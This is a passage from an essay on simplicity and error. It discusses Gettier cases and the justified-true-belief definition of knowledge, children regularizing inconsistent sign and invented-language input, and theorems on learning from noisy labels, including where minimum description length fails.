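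Much depends on whether justified true belief (JTB) is the simpler and more natural candidate. Peter Klein suggested to Weatherson that Gettier cases show it isn't. Some justified beliefs are true for reasons connected with their justification, and others are true by coincidence. On this view, JTB groups together two largely unrelated things, and the fourth condition separates them. Weatherson finds this at least initially compelling.

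In a related objection, Turri argues that a definition with a suitable fourth condition, though longer than JTB, is more systematic because it relates knowledge to one more important concept. That seems right, but any further condition that uses an important concept would make a definition more systematic in the same way, so the test would do little to stop a definition from growing.

Weinberg and Crowley (2009), in *Loose Constitutivity and Armchair Philosophy*, doubt that philosophers can tell by reflection which definition is more natural, for example whether justified true belief (JTB) is more natural than true belief from a reliable source. Even the comparison between JTB and JTB with a fourth condition is uncertain. Every case that meets the longer definition also meets the shorter one, so fewer physical states can realize the longer one. If a complete analysis had to list all those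 states, it would be shorter for the definition with more words. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, later weakened the underlying premise by arguing that, on Lewis's own view, "use plus naturalness" is a fallible rule of thumb and not his theory of meaning.

Weinberg and Crowley also object to Jackman's alternative, which relies on *charity*, the principle that we should interpret people so that as many of their important beliefs as possible are true. To apply it, we need to know what is true. A biologist can tell us what is true of whales, but the parties disagree about what is true of knowledge. We can interpret people who deny that the woman knows the time as meaning JTB and wrongly believing that luck matters, or as meaning something stricter and being right. Jackman replied that there may be no rival interpretations that are really coherent if we give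 enough weight to people's central commitments. But as Weinberg and Crowley point out, most people have no central commitments about cases like the stopped clock, so this weighting may not help where philosophers most need it.

### More noise means simpler curves

In *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, Weinberg later defended JTB as a live possibility on other grounds. He starts from the economist Robin Hanson's remarks about moral judgments. When we expect large errors in our data, we should prefer a simpler curve, because such errors produce bumps that look like changes in the curve itself. Weinberg's motto is "more noise means simpler curves". He thinks that judgments about knowledge are noisy, especially those about Gettier cases, so philosophers should hesitate to complicate a definition to fit them.

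The Akaike criterion shows why the motto is sound. Kowalenko applied it to dispositions, and Weinberg mentions it as a possible model for philosophers. Its penalty for an extra parameter is 2σ², where σ is the scatter, so the penalty grows as the scatter does. A new parameter has to reduce the sum of squared distances by more than 2 if σ is 1, and by more than 18 if σ is 3.

Weinberg gives plenty of evidence that judgments about Gettier cases are unstable. In one experiment, participants read a story in which a detective "thought" a suspect was guilty, and his belief was justified but true only by luck. When they later filled in the missing verb from memory, nearly half wrote that he "knew". Other researchers found that people are less inclined to deny knowledge if they have just read about a justified belief that was false. People are also less inclined to deny it in a stopped-clock case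 than in one where the belief comes from what somebody said. And they tend to say a man knows he has a pen if someone has swapped it for a nearly identical one, but not if an entirely different kind of fact makes his belief true.

Such effects change how common the denials are but don't usually reverse them. Weinberg says that even a small majority in favor of knowledge is extremely rare in the two classic kinds of Gettier case, the stopped clock and the belief that turns out to be true because of a different fact. Random mistakes can't easily explain this. If the woman did know the time, and people made random mistakes one time in five, about 20 in 100 would deny that she knew it. Mistakes would produce a steady majority of denials only if they tended to go in one direction. Weatherson, arguing a different point, observes that the judgments do go in one direction across the whole subject,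 since virtually all the counterexamples to definitions of knowledge satisfy the definition but don't seem to be knowledge.

With enough data, the Akaike criterion will fit any regular tendency, so noise can only delay its choice of the more complicated definition. Weinberg says that philosophers can't yet measure how badly the definition of knowledge as justified true belief fits, and he doesn't claim that it offers the best trade-off between simplicity and fit. He says the same reasoning might favor the even simpler theory that knowledge is just true belief. He also suggests that people may be noticing something real in Gettier cases, such as luck, that belongs in epistemology but not in the definition of knowledge.

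### A hospital in 23 countries and a county of fake barns

The case for treating judgments about Gettier cases as noise would be stronger if people in different cultures disagreed about them. In 2001 Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published preliminary evidence that they did. East Asian participants, for example, split almost evenly. Later attempts to replicate the result failed, as Weinberg himself reports. In a study of the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, the proportion of participants who said the person in a Gettier case had knowledge was well below half in every country.

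*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, by Machery, Stich and colleagues, extended the work to 2,838 participants at 24 sites in 23 countries, counting Hong Kong separately, and in 17 languages. Participants read about Paul Jones, whose wife Mary hasn't come home. He calls a hospital, learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and rushes out. That patient is a different Mary Jones, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. Participants said whether Paul knew that his wife was hospitalized. A second question offered a choice between "he knew" and "he thought he knew", because people sometimes say "know" when they only mean that someone feels certain.

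The researchers dropped participants who misunderstood the story or thought Paul unjustified, which left 2,230. The second exclusion matters because someone who thinks Paul's belief was unjustified can accept JTB and still deny that he knew.

On the first question, people in 15 countries were more likely than those in France to deny that Paul knew. The largest gap was with Brazil, where the odds of a denial were about 4.5 times as high. (If half of the French participants had denied it, about 82 percent of the Brazilians would have.) Gender made no difference. Together, site, gender, age, personality and habits of thought accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation between people, on a common but rough measure. So Weinberg is right that the strength of the tendency varies from place to place, but the failed replications did not find the cultural split that would have best supported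 his argument.

Another result counts against attributing the denials to haste or inattention. Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three problems in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. The odds of denying that Paul knew were about twice as high for those who solved all three as for those who solved none. Weinberg himself cites an experiment by Turri in which people were close to neutral on a plain Gettier case but denied knowledge when the story drew attention to its structure.

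The noise argument is more convincing for a case that many philosophers added to Gettier's. Henry correctly identifies a barn, unaware that nearly everything else in the county that looks like a barn is a papier-mâché fake. Many philosophers have said that he doesn't know it's a barn, because he could so easily have looked at a fake, and some added conditions to their definitions of knowledge to exclude him. David Colaço and colleagues (2014), and Turri and two colleagues (2015), tested cases of this kind on people without philosophical training. Weinberg concludes from these results that there is very little evidence that people in general think the person in such cases lacks knowledge.

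*Registered replication report* (2024) complicates this. Many laboratories retested the 2015 finding on 4,724 people in 19 regions, using three stories. Each participant judged cases with and without luck. They were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases than in the Gettier-type ones, so the tendency exists, but its size varied with the story and was smallest for the one from 2015. A definition with a clause designed to exclude Henry would be fitted to a weak tendency that philosophers had thought was strong.

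### Rules of thumb that give contradictory answers

Agreement across cultures doesn't show that a judgment is correct, since people all over the world see the same visual illusions. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, thinks many supposed counterexamples in philosophy have a similar origin. We judge cases by *heuristics*, rules of thumb that are quick and usually reliable, and we don't notice when one fails. Everyone needs such rules, so the resulting errors may be nearly universal. Williamson distinguishes this worry from the claim that judgments vary with ethnicity or gender.

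One of his examples is the rule that small changes don't matter. Suppose we read that Mary was in London when a man whistled at her, and that she stepped towards him and slapped him. If someone asks where she was when she slapped him, we answer "in London". This doesn't strictly follow, because the step might have taken her across the boundary, but we ignore that possibility, and we are almost always right to ignore it.

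We use the same rule for heaps. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away doesn't seem to stop it from being a heap. Applying the rule 9,999 times implies that a single grain is a heap, which we firmly deny. The rule and our other judgments can't all be correct, but the rule need only fail at one step, so it may be right 9,998 times out of 9,999. Choosing the simplest fit wouldn't reveal the failure. If we asked people only whether removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap, the simplest fit to their answers would be the rule itself, just as the simplest fit to Clara's sums was addition without carrying.

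London is more helpful because it has a boundary on a map. If Mary keeps walking in a straight line, one of her steps takes her out of the city, although the rule implies that she is still in it. This failure gives us a reason, independent of any theory of heaps, to distrust the rule when it is applied to heaps.

Williamson also limits what can count as a heuristic. It should be simple, fast and useful for a common problem, and we shouldn't add qualifications whenever it gives a wrong answer, because people in a hurry couldn't apply them. A defender of JTB therefore can't explain the denials by a "heuristic" that operates only in Gettier cases, since such a rule would amount to the fourth condition.

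Williamson draws his examples from heaps, conditional sentences, reports of belief and the weighing of reasons. None of them explains why people would wrongly deny that the woman at the station knows the time. When he mentions knowledge, he suggests that we may credit people with knowing any truth unless we see a particular obstacle. That rule would lead us to attribute too much knowledge when we overlook an obstacle, so the people who say the woman knows would be more likely to be mistaken than those who deny it. The rule also fits the finding that denials increase when a story draws attention to its structure.

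### Testing a proposed source of error

Stephen Hetherington thinks that people in Gettier cases do know, but only just, because they could so easily have been wrong. On his account, we mistakenly deny that they know because we sense that something is amiss and confuse barely knowing with not knowing.

Turri tests Hetherington's explanation by looking for the same confusion elsewhere. Catherine sees a cat in her yard and believes one is there, although she is so upset by some news that she could easily have failed to notice it. Courtney faces a firing squad, all ten rifles fail to fire, and she laughs that she is lucky to be alive. Both came very close to not knowing, yet we don't hesitate to say that Catherine knows there is a cat and Courtney knows she is alive. These are Turri's own judgments, not survey results, but they are hard to dispute. Hetherington could reply that the confusion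 arises only with the kind of luck found in Gettier cases, but then his explanation would lose the independent support it needs.

Turri also describes a case that seems to support JTB. Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair and concludes that her husband is home. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband is asleep in another chair that she can't see. Most philosophers say Mary doesn't know her husband is home. Now suppose she has secretly implanted a chip in her husband's neck, and when she sees the man, she runs to the next room and uses the chip to give her husband a painful shock. It is natural to say she knew she was hurting him, and she could hardly have known that without knowing he was home. Since she has the same evidence in both versions, perhaps she knew in the first version too.

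Turri thinks the best reply is that blame distorts our judgment, because saying she "knew" makes her sound worse. Experiments give this some support. Weinberg reports that people are more willing to say someone knew an action would have a certain side effect if the side effect was bad, and that this can lead a majority to attribute knowledge even in Gettier cases. Similar effects appear in judgments about causation. One could answer that moral stakes really affect what a person knows, though Weinberg suspects few epistemologists would accept this. If blame does distort these judgments, the error has a source that researchers identified outside the Gettier dispute, and correcting for it removes some of the evidence for JTB.

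The fourth condition can also have independent support. Turri points out that a microwave oven can cause water to boil in two ways. Normally it heats the water, but a faulty wire might instead start a fire that disables the oven's heating and boils the water. The boiling shows the oven's power to boil water only in the first case. Turri defines knowledge as true belief that shows the believer's intellectual powers in the same sense. We draw this distinction for ovens without thinking about knowledge, and from it one could predict that JTB would fail in the sort of case that Gettier described. Henry, in his county, sees the real barn in the normal way, so on this definition he seems to know that it is a barn, as most people without philosophical training say he does.

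Such support counts for only a little when explanations are compared by description length. If people already use the distinction for ovens, a sender who has stated it once can refer back to it in a few bits when defining knowledge. But a sender who has described some source of error once can refer back to that in just as few bits. The explanation that reuses more of what the sender has already stated is shortened more, whether or not the labels it explains are mistakes.

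We can find out the right answer about Galileo's mountains and the boundary of London without trusting the judgment under suspicion, which a shorter description doesn't let us do. If a habit of judgment fails in such cases, we can discount it in cases we can't check, even if everyone shares it and it has a simple description. Grice's explanation of "voluntary" comes close to this standard, because people avoid pointless remarks in all sorts of conversation, including ones where nobody doubts the facts. A defender of JTB would need to find a habit that leads people both to deny knowledge in Gettier cases and to say plainly false things about something else.

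## The deaf child who signed more correctly than his parents

Philosophers who argue about "knowledge" can rely on the rest of their English, but a child learning a first language has only the usage of the people around her, and some of it may be wrong. *When learners surpass their models* (2004), by Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport, describes Simon, a deaf boy who learned American Sign Language (ASL) only from his parents. They were also deaf, and both had learned ASL after the age of 15. People who start a language that late usually keep making grammatical mistakes, and his parents made many.

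Singleton and Newport tested Simon at age seven and compared him with his parents and with eight children of native signers. They asked each person to describe short filmed events in which something moved. An ASL verb of motion combines several *morphemes*, or meaningful parts. For example, the hand's movement shows the path and its shape shows what kind of thing is moving, and a signer can get one right and the other wrong. Chen and Schuler (2022) report in *Adults regularize variation when linguistic cues suggest low input reliability* that Simon's parents produced the correct movement morphemes about 65 percent of the time and Simon 88 percent. He did as well as children his age who had learned from native signers.

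So a learner can become more correct than everyone he learned from, as a strong AI model sometimes does when weaker models label its training data. The simplicity proposal offers a natural explanation. Each sign the child's parents made was a label that applied a form to an event. If they used the correct form most often and scattered their mistakes among several others, the simplest good fit is a rule that always uses the most common form, with the parents' other forms listed as exceptions.

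### The handshape for vehicles

Simon did less well with handshapes, and in one case he made his parents' most common form more regular even though it was wrong. For vehicles, his father used an incorrect handshape 67 percent of the time and his mother 47 percent, while Simon used it 73 percent of the time, according to the mathematical study *When Learners Surpass Their Models* (Mandelshtam and Komarova, 2014). *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2009) cites this handshape as a sign that he wasn't learning ASL from someone else.

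Vehicles are the only clear example of Simon's trouble with handshapes coming from consistent mistakes by his parents. For airplanes, his parents used the correct handshape 44 and 11 percent of the time, but he reached 67 percent. Mandelshtam and Komarova point out that this could happen if the parents used several wrong forms, each rarer than the correct one. For the second object in a scene, such as a tree that a car passes, the parents scored 43 and 37 percent and Simon scored 59.

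The original study offered other explanations for Simon's difficulty. These handshapes form a complex system, and seeing inconsistent signing may slow a child's learning, which could be why Simon at seven still signed them like a much younger child of native signers. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, add that even children of native signers learn these handshapes late, and that Simon was more consistent than his parents with them too.

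### Teaching children an inconsistent language

One family can't show why a child regularizes what he sees, so Carla Hudson Kam and Newport taught people invented languages. These were consistent except for their *determiners*, short words that followed the nouns and worked roughly like "the". In the 2005 experiments, adults heard determiners after 45, 60, 75 or 100 percent of the nouns, and in the first three groups nothing predicted which nouns would have one. When the adults described new scenes, they used determiners about as often as they had heard them. At least three-quarters of the adults in each inconsistent group followed no rule.

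In the 2009 experiments, 22 children aged five to seven learned a small language in which the main determiner followed 60 percent of the nouns in sentences. The other nouns had no determiner, or one of a few rarer ones, at random. Nineteen of the 22 children followed some rule in their own sentences, with at most one exception, compared with 2 of 12 adults. But only 8 had settled on the main determiner. Another 8 left determiners out, one child always used the same rare determiner, and two invented rules of their own, such as using a determiner with objects but never with subjects.

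The children had first learned the nouns in isolation, without determiners, which may explain why they left determiners out even though most nouns in sentences had one. Hudson Kam and Newport calculated in 2005 that, counting those lessons, children who heard a determiner after 60 percent of the nouns in sentences heard one after only 35 percent of nouns overall. The most common pattern therefore depends on how much of what a child hears we count.

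In *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* (2022), Austin, Schuler and colleagues used even smaller languages and got a clearer result. The table shows how often each group used the main determiner.

| How often the main determiner occurred | Children aged 5–6 | Children aged 7–8 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67%, with one other at random | 86% | not tested | 67% |
| 67%, but each noun always had the same one | 67% | not tested | 70% |
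| 60%, with one other at random | 73% | 60% | 63% |
| 40%, with eleven others at random | 81% | 49% | 45% |

Each group had 8 to 16 people, so the percentages are rough. Still, the younger children evidently didn't need a majority form, only one that was more common than the alternatives. Austin and colleagues mention a deaf girl, Sarah, who at age ten produced the required ASL motion morphemes 76 percent of the time, though her hearing mother did so only about 15 percent of the time.

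The second language in the table is the most instructive for the simplicity proposal. A third of its nouns always took the rarer determiner, and the children learned which ones. They cut back on the rarer form only when nothing predicted it. MDL would make the same distinction, giving those nouns a clause and putting randomly occurring determiners on the exception list.

But the children may not have regarded the forms they avoided as mistakes. The researchers also asked them to rate sentences by pointing to smiling or frowning faces. In the 60 percent language, the younger children rated the rarer determiner almost as highly as the main one, and well above one they had never heard. In the 40 percent language, they rated the second most common determiner much lower. The evidence is therefore mixed, and young children find such questions hard.

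### A learner with no preference for simple rules

Children might regularize for reasons unrelated to simplicity. Mandelshtam and Komarova describe a learner who never compares one rule with another. She can be pictured on a ladder with rungs numbered from 0 to 10. On rung 7, she uses form A seven times in ten and form B the other three. She moves up a rung whenever she hears A and down a rung whenever she hears B, unless she is already at the end. If her parents use A more than half the time, she drifts upward and spends most of her time near the top.

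Let L be the number of steps on the ladder and ν the share of the time that her parents use A, and let λ = ν/(1 − ν). After enough examples, she is λ times as likely to be on any rung as on the one below it, and her average use of A is

P = 1 + (1/L) × [(L + 1)/(λ^(L+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)].

When ν is more than one half, P is greater than ν for any ladder with two or more steps, and P approaches 1 as L grows. Newport and her colleagues call this increase *frequency boosting*. Adding steps increases the boost but makes the ladder take longer to climb.

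With ten steps, a child whose parents use the correct form 65 percent of the time will use it 88 percent of the time, as Simon did for movement. Simon's parents used the wrong handshape for vehicles 57 percent of the time on average. The same ladder predicts that he would use that handshape 74 percent of the time, and he used it 73 percent of the time. The formula assumes only two competing forms, and ten is the number of steps that fits the first result, but the second prediction needs no further adjustment. One mechanism can therefore account for both his improvement in movement and his error in handshape.

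Mandelshtam and Komarova say that their learner has no built-in bias about the patterns in a language, but it does have a built-in tendency to boost. A learner that simply reproduced the proportions of the forms it heard would boost nothing, even with the same examples. So the model shows that children could regularize without a bias toward simple rules, but not that they learn without any bias.

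Regularizing can also make predictions more accurate. If a light flashes at random on 70 percent of trials, someone who predicts a flash on 70 percent of them is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone who always predicts a flash is right 70 percent of the time. Yet adults usually match the proportions, as Hudson Kam and Newport note. Other explanations for why children regularize more than adults are that children have weaker memory for rare forms, or that they are born expecting languages to have fixed rules. Austin and colleagues consider their results compatible with either explanation, and report that attempts to make adults regularize by straining their memories have had mixed success.

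MDL doesn't settle which learner is right, because the child and the adult could store the same description of what they have heard, a rule with its exceptions. The adult reproduces the exceptions about as often as she heard them, while the child mostly follows the rule. We need some further reason to call the exceptions mistakes, as the simplicity proposal does.

### When learners suspect a mistake

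Adults do regularize if the inconsistency is complicated enough. When Hudson Kam and Newport kept the main determiner at 60 percent but divided the rest among 16 rare ones, adults used the main one almost 90 percent of the time. Children also sometimes reproduce variation. Chen and Schuler cite a seven-year-old, David, who sometimes dropped the last sound of words like "west" and "sand". Like his parents, he did so more often before certain sounds and in casual conversation. The pattern in his parents' variation presumably helped him, but they also cite a study in which children learned variation that had no pattern.

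An experiment tested whether people regularize more when they think a speaker is unreliable. 134 adults learned a written language in which one plural marker appeared 60 percent of the time and four others shared the rest. Some read that the sentences came from an experimenter, and others that they came from an earlier participant who had worked under time pressure and might have made mistakes. For some in each group, the rare markers looked like typing errors, such as "kka" or "kq" for "ka". Participants regularized more only when the rare markers looked like typing errors and the supposed author was someone likely to make them.

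Everyone who saw the error-like markers saw the same kind of record, whoever they thought had written it, so the simplicity of the fit can't explain why some of them regularized more. Those who did had a reason, based on their beliefs about the writer, to think the rare markers were mistakes. In a spoken version, participants regularized more when the rare markers sounded like slips of pronunciation, whatever they had heard about the speaker.

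Simon may have had similar clues, since his parents signed less fluently than native signers and made different kinds of mistakes. Chen and Schuler leave for later work the question of whether children use such clues when they learn grammar.

### "Mice" and "mouses"

A tendency that removes scattered mistakes can also remove correct forms. A child who says "mouses" or "goed" has applied a regular rule where English has an exception. Linguists call this *overregularization*. If she thinks "mice" is a mistake, she is treating correct English the way Simon treated his parents' mistakes.

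Suppose she has heard 1,000 plurals, all of them regular except "mice". If "mice" came up twice, listing the two places takes 19 bits, while a clause saying that "mouse" becomes "mice" might take 30. The simplest fit leaves out the clause, so under the proposal "mice" was a mistake both times. If "mice" came up ten times, the list takes 78 bits, so the simplest fit includes the clause instead. The same switch made the proposal count distant raccoons as cats, but here it gives the right answer.

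Children's errors fit this pattern fairly well. In *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (1992), Gary Marcus and colleagues found that the more often parents used an irregular past tense, the less often their children regularized it. These errors were rare, at a median of 2.5 percent of irregular past tenses, and the researchers argued that they happen when a child fails to recall the irregular form in time. If so, a child who says "goed" may still know "went" and not consider that form a mistake.

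According to the linguist Charles Yang's *Tolerance Principle*, set out in *The Price of Linguistic Productivity* (2016), a child will extend a rule to new words only if at most N/ln N of the N words the rule should cover are exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. The limit is 21 exceptions for 100 words and 144 for 1,000, so the share of exceptions allowed falls from about a fifth to about a seventh.

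Yang derives the limit from the time needed to find the right form. Without a rule, a child would have to search a list of all N words, starting with the most common. Because a few words make up much of what people say, this takes only about N/ln N steps on average. With a rule, she first has to check that a word isn't an exception, so every regular word takes as many steps as there are exceptions. Once the exceptions exceed roughly N/ln N, the rule no longer saves time. Yang's measure is also a kind of simplicity, but it counts search steps instead of bits, and it counts each word once, however often the child hears it.

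Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Newport tested the principle in 2016 with an invented language of nine nouns, for which the limit is four exceptions. Children who heard five regular nouns and four exceptions also used the regular marker with new nouns, but those who heard three regular nouns and six exceptions did not. Yang also points to Adam, a boy whose early speech researchers recorded. When Adam first said "feeled", he had used 300 verbs, 57 of them irregular. The limit for 300 verbs is about 53 exceptions, so he formed the rule slightly earlier than the principle allows. Yang suggests that the recordings missed some of his regular verbs, and a precise limit is hard to test without knowing exactly which words a child knows.

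Critics of the principle, including Adele Goldberg and Vsevolod Kapatsinski, doubt that there is a sharp threshold, because speakers sometimes extend minor patterns too. When researchers ask English speakers for the past tense of the made-up verb "spling", some answer "splung", although the regular rule is available. The derivation also makes the strong assumption that people search memory one word at a time. And even if Yang is right, the principle predicts only whether a child will keep a rule. Twenty-one exceptions among 100 words are within the limit whether they are irregular plurals or mistakes that her parents always make.

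### The usage of other signers

Hudson Kam and Newport distinguish "went" from late learners' mistakes by its consistency, since "went" is always the past tense of "go". Consistency separates it from scattered errors, but less clearly from the handshape Simon's parents used for vehicles. Each is the form a child encounters most often for one meaning, so a child who learns from what she encounters will learn both. Singleton and Newport could tell the handshape was wrong because they compared the family with native signers, from whom Simon had never learned.

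Whether it was also wrong by his parents' own standards depends on whose signing they were trying to follow. They had learned an existing language from other people and presumably would have accepted a correction from a native signer. The adults who first spoke Tok Pisin, a language that grew out of contact between speakers of different languages in Papua New Guinea, had no native speakers to correct them. Their children made the language more regular, much as Simon did with ASL, but they were its first native speakers, so no older native speakers' usage could show that they had it wrong.

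## Labelers who err at random and labelers who err on hard cases

Singleton and Newport could compare Simon's parents' signing with that of native signers. A learner who has only the labels can sometimes recover the intended concept without such a comparison. There are theorems about when this is possible for idealized labelers whose mistakes follow a stated rule.

### A fixed chance of error

The simplest of these labelers mislabels each case with the same probability η, which is less than one half. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates this with a customs official learning to recognize smugglers on sight. During her training, inspectors search every traveler and tell her who was smuggling. They occasionally miss hidden contraband, or blame an innocent traveler because someone else hid contraband in his luggage. These mistakes are independent of one another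 and of what the traveler looks like.

Suppose the official is choosing among N rules, one of which picks out the smugglers exactly. Angluin and Laird prove that, with enough reports, she can simply choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. Consider a rule that is wrong about a share d of travelers. It disagrees with a report when the rule is wrong and the report is right, or when the rule is right and the report is wrong. The chance of this is

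d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the reports. Because 1 − 2η is positive, any rule that makes mistakes disagrees more often. Errors in the reports bring the rules' scores closer together but leave their order unchanged.

In a short record, a bad rule may still come out ahead by luck. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about at least a share ε of travelers. In the long run it disagrees with the reports more often than the correct rule does, by at least ε(1 − 2η). If every rule's observed score is within half that distance of its long-run score, no bad rule can win. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that any one rule's score strays further than this. Adding up those chances for all N rules shows that the official avoids every bad rule, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of reports is at least

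2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the full proof. With a million rules and ε = δ = 0.05, about 39,000 reports are enough if one in five is wrong, and about 350,000 if two in five are. If no reports were wrong, about 340 would be enough, because she could discard a rule after a single disagreement. She may need fewer than the formula gives, since Laird also found a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

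Simplicity matters here only because it limits N, the number of rules considered. There are about a million descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so the official could consider every rule that short without preferring the shorter ones. At η = 0.2, allowing one more bit doubles the number of rules but adds only about 1,500 to the 39,000 reports needed.

She doesn't need to know how often the inspectors are wrong. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the reports and every other rule disagrees with more, so the lowest disagreement rate approaches η as the record grows. Angluin and Laird's procedure guesses that η is below 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, with a larger sample each time, and stops when the lowest disagreement rate supports the guess.

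She does have to assume that η is below one half. A labeler who is wrong about cats 70 percent of the time produces the same labels as one who uses "cat" for everything except cats and is wrong 30 percent of the time. If η is one half, the labels contain no information about the concept.

Finding the best rule can also take too long. Angluin and Laird show that even if every rule is just a list of features that must all be present, finding the list with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. For rules of this kind, the official can instead test features one at a time, and the result will be accurate enough even if it isn't the best fit.

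Mistakes with a pattern needn't do harm. Diochnos presents a theorem by Sloan about an adversary who, for each label, has probability η of getting a chance to falsify it. He can look at the case and everything that came before when deciding whether to use that chance. The number of labels that is enough when errors are random is still enough here. We can treat him as first using every chance and then restoring some of the correct labels. Each restored label removes one disagreement from the correct rule and at most one from any other, so the correct rule keeps its lead. An inspector who calls every nervous traveler a smuggler whenever he is distracted therefore does no lasting damage, provided he is distracted at random and less than half the time.

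The adversary is more dangerous if he can choose which labels to falsify. Suppose he picks a group that makes up 5 percent of travelers and falsifies slightly more than half of the reports about it. Only about 2.5 percent of all reports are then wrong, but a rule that misclassifies the whole group fits them better than the correct rule. Diochnos works out an attack of this kind in detail.

### Error rates that depend on the case

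A labeler can concentrate her mistakes in the same way without meaning to. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that hard, ambiguous or degraded cases are more likely to be mislabeled, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray. Suppose a radiologist labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "not pneumonia", and she is more likely to err on some than on others.

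If the labeler's chance of error is below one half for every X-ray, the best predictor of her labels is still the truth. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove this in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016). Most of her labels are right for each kind of X-ray, so a learner that predicts the most common label for each kind will be right about all of them. A classifier that predicts her labels nearly as well as the best predictor also stays close to the truth. If her chance of error never exceeds 40 percent, a classifier that disagrees with her labels one percentage point more often than the best predictor does is wrong about at most 5 percent of X-rays.

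Menon and colleagues warn that this may fail if the learner can't choose freely among classifiers. A strong preference for simple hypotheses limits the choice. Suppose only two hypotheses are simple enough to consider. The first is wrong about 10 percent of X-rays, all of them clear ones that the radiologist never mislabels. The second is wrong about 15 percent, all of them blurry ones that she mislabels 40 percent of the time. The first hypothesis's mistakes add 10 percentage points to its disagreement with her labels. The second's add only 3, because on those blurry X-rays wrong predictions disagree with 60 percent of her labels and right ones with 40 percent. The second hypothesis therefore fits her labels better, even though it makes more mistakes.

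If a labeler is wrong more than half the time on some cases, even a learner with unlimited labels and a free choice of classifiers can't recover the concept from the labels alone. Suppose she labels faint, early cases "pneumonia" 40 percent of the time and labels all other cases correctly. Her labels would look the same whether those faint cases are pneumonia and she misses 60 percent of them, or they aren't and she mislabels 40 percent of them.

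| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Her concept of pneumonia | includes faint cases | excludes faint cases |
| Correct label for a faint case | "pneumonia" | "not pneumonia" |
| How often she labels faint cases wrongly | 60% | 40% |
| How often she labels them "pneumonia" | 40% | 40% |

The two worlds produce the same labels with the same probabilities, so a method that uses only the labels can't distinguish them, and any answer it gives is wrong in at least one.

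A low overall error rate doesn't prevent this. In an example from Angluin and Laird, the labeler is wrong 60 percent of the time on one case in ten and 48 percent of the time on the rest. Her concept covers all the cases, so it disagrees with 49.2 percent of her labels. A hypothesis that leaves out the rarer kind of case disagrees with only 47.2 percent. For this reason, *Model-agnostic information transfer* requires her labels to be informative about each kind of case, not just on average.

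*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on a learner's error when that requirement fails. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the more common label for a case may be wrong in up to 10 percent of cases. In the worst case, any method that uses only the labels will be wrong about at least 5 percent of all cases, the same rate as tossing a coin for the doubtful 10 percent. With enough data and a suitable set of classifiers, a learner that fits the labels as they stand will be wrong about at most 10 percent. More elaborate methods therefore have little room to improve on this unless they assume something more about the labeler.

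The learner may also be unable to recover the error rates when it doesn't see everything that bears on the answer. Suppose the radiologist has examined the patients too, but the learner knows only whether each X-ray shows a shadow. She labels 80 percent of the patients with a shadow "pneumonia", and 10 percent of those without one. Perhaps these are the true proportions of patients with pneumonia, and she is never wrong. Or perhaps everyone with a shadow has pneumonia and nobody else does, and she misses a fifth of the sick patients and wrongly diagnoses a tenth of the healthy ones. In the second explanation, her chance of error depends only on whether the patient is sick, which is one of the simplest kinds of error that statisticians study. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that even for errors of this kind, the labels don't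 determine the error rates without further assumptions.

### Right on easy cases, noisy on hard ones

Someone who only wanted to predict the radiologist's labels wouldn't care which world was real, because the best predictor is the same in both. Grünwald and Langford prove that MDL can fail to find that predictor however much data it has, even if the labeler is right more often than not on every case.

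The construction includes a labeler who is always right on easy cases and erratic on hard ones. Suppose 40 percent of cases are easy and she mislabels one in three of the rest, so 20 percent of all her labels are wrong. The learner's hypotheses are her intended concept and an infinite numbered list of rivals. Every rival is correct on easy cases, but its answers on hard cases are no better than coin tosses and are independent of the other rivals' answers. In the long run, the intended concept disagrees with 20 percent of her labels, and each rival disagrees with 30 percent.

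After 1,000 labels, the intended concept has about 200 exceptions, which take about 717 bits to list. A rival has no exceptions if it happens to match her labels on all of the roughly 600 hard cases. Any particular rival has a one in 2^600 chance of this, but the supply of rivals is endless, so one of the first 2^600 or so will probably match. Sending that rival's number takes about 600 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. This is around 100 bits shorter than the exception list, so MDL selects the rival.

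The rival matched by luck, so it will disagree with about 30 percent of her later labels. With more data, MDL switches from one lucky rival to another and never settles on the intended concept. By 10,000 labels, recording the intended concept's exceptions takes about 7,200 bits, while some other rival, much further down the list, has matched every label so far and takes little more than 6,000 bits to identify.

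Under the simplicity proposal, the labeler has made no mistakes, and what she means differs from her intended concept on about half of the hard cases. This failure differs from the raccoon case, where the clause MDL added did predict her next label.

This happens because the formula allows for exceptions anywhere in the record, whereas this labeler's mistakes are all among the hard cases. If the sender could state that first, listing which 200 of the 600 hard labels are wrong would take only about 546 bits, and the intended concept would win. Noting that all of Ben's lapses came in long sums gives a similar saving. The learner could recognize the hard cases, because they are the ones on which the rivals disagree. But the formula can't use this information, because it has a single error rate for all cases.

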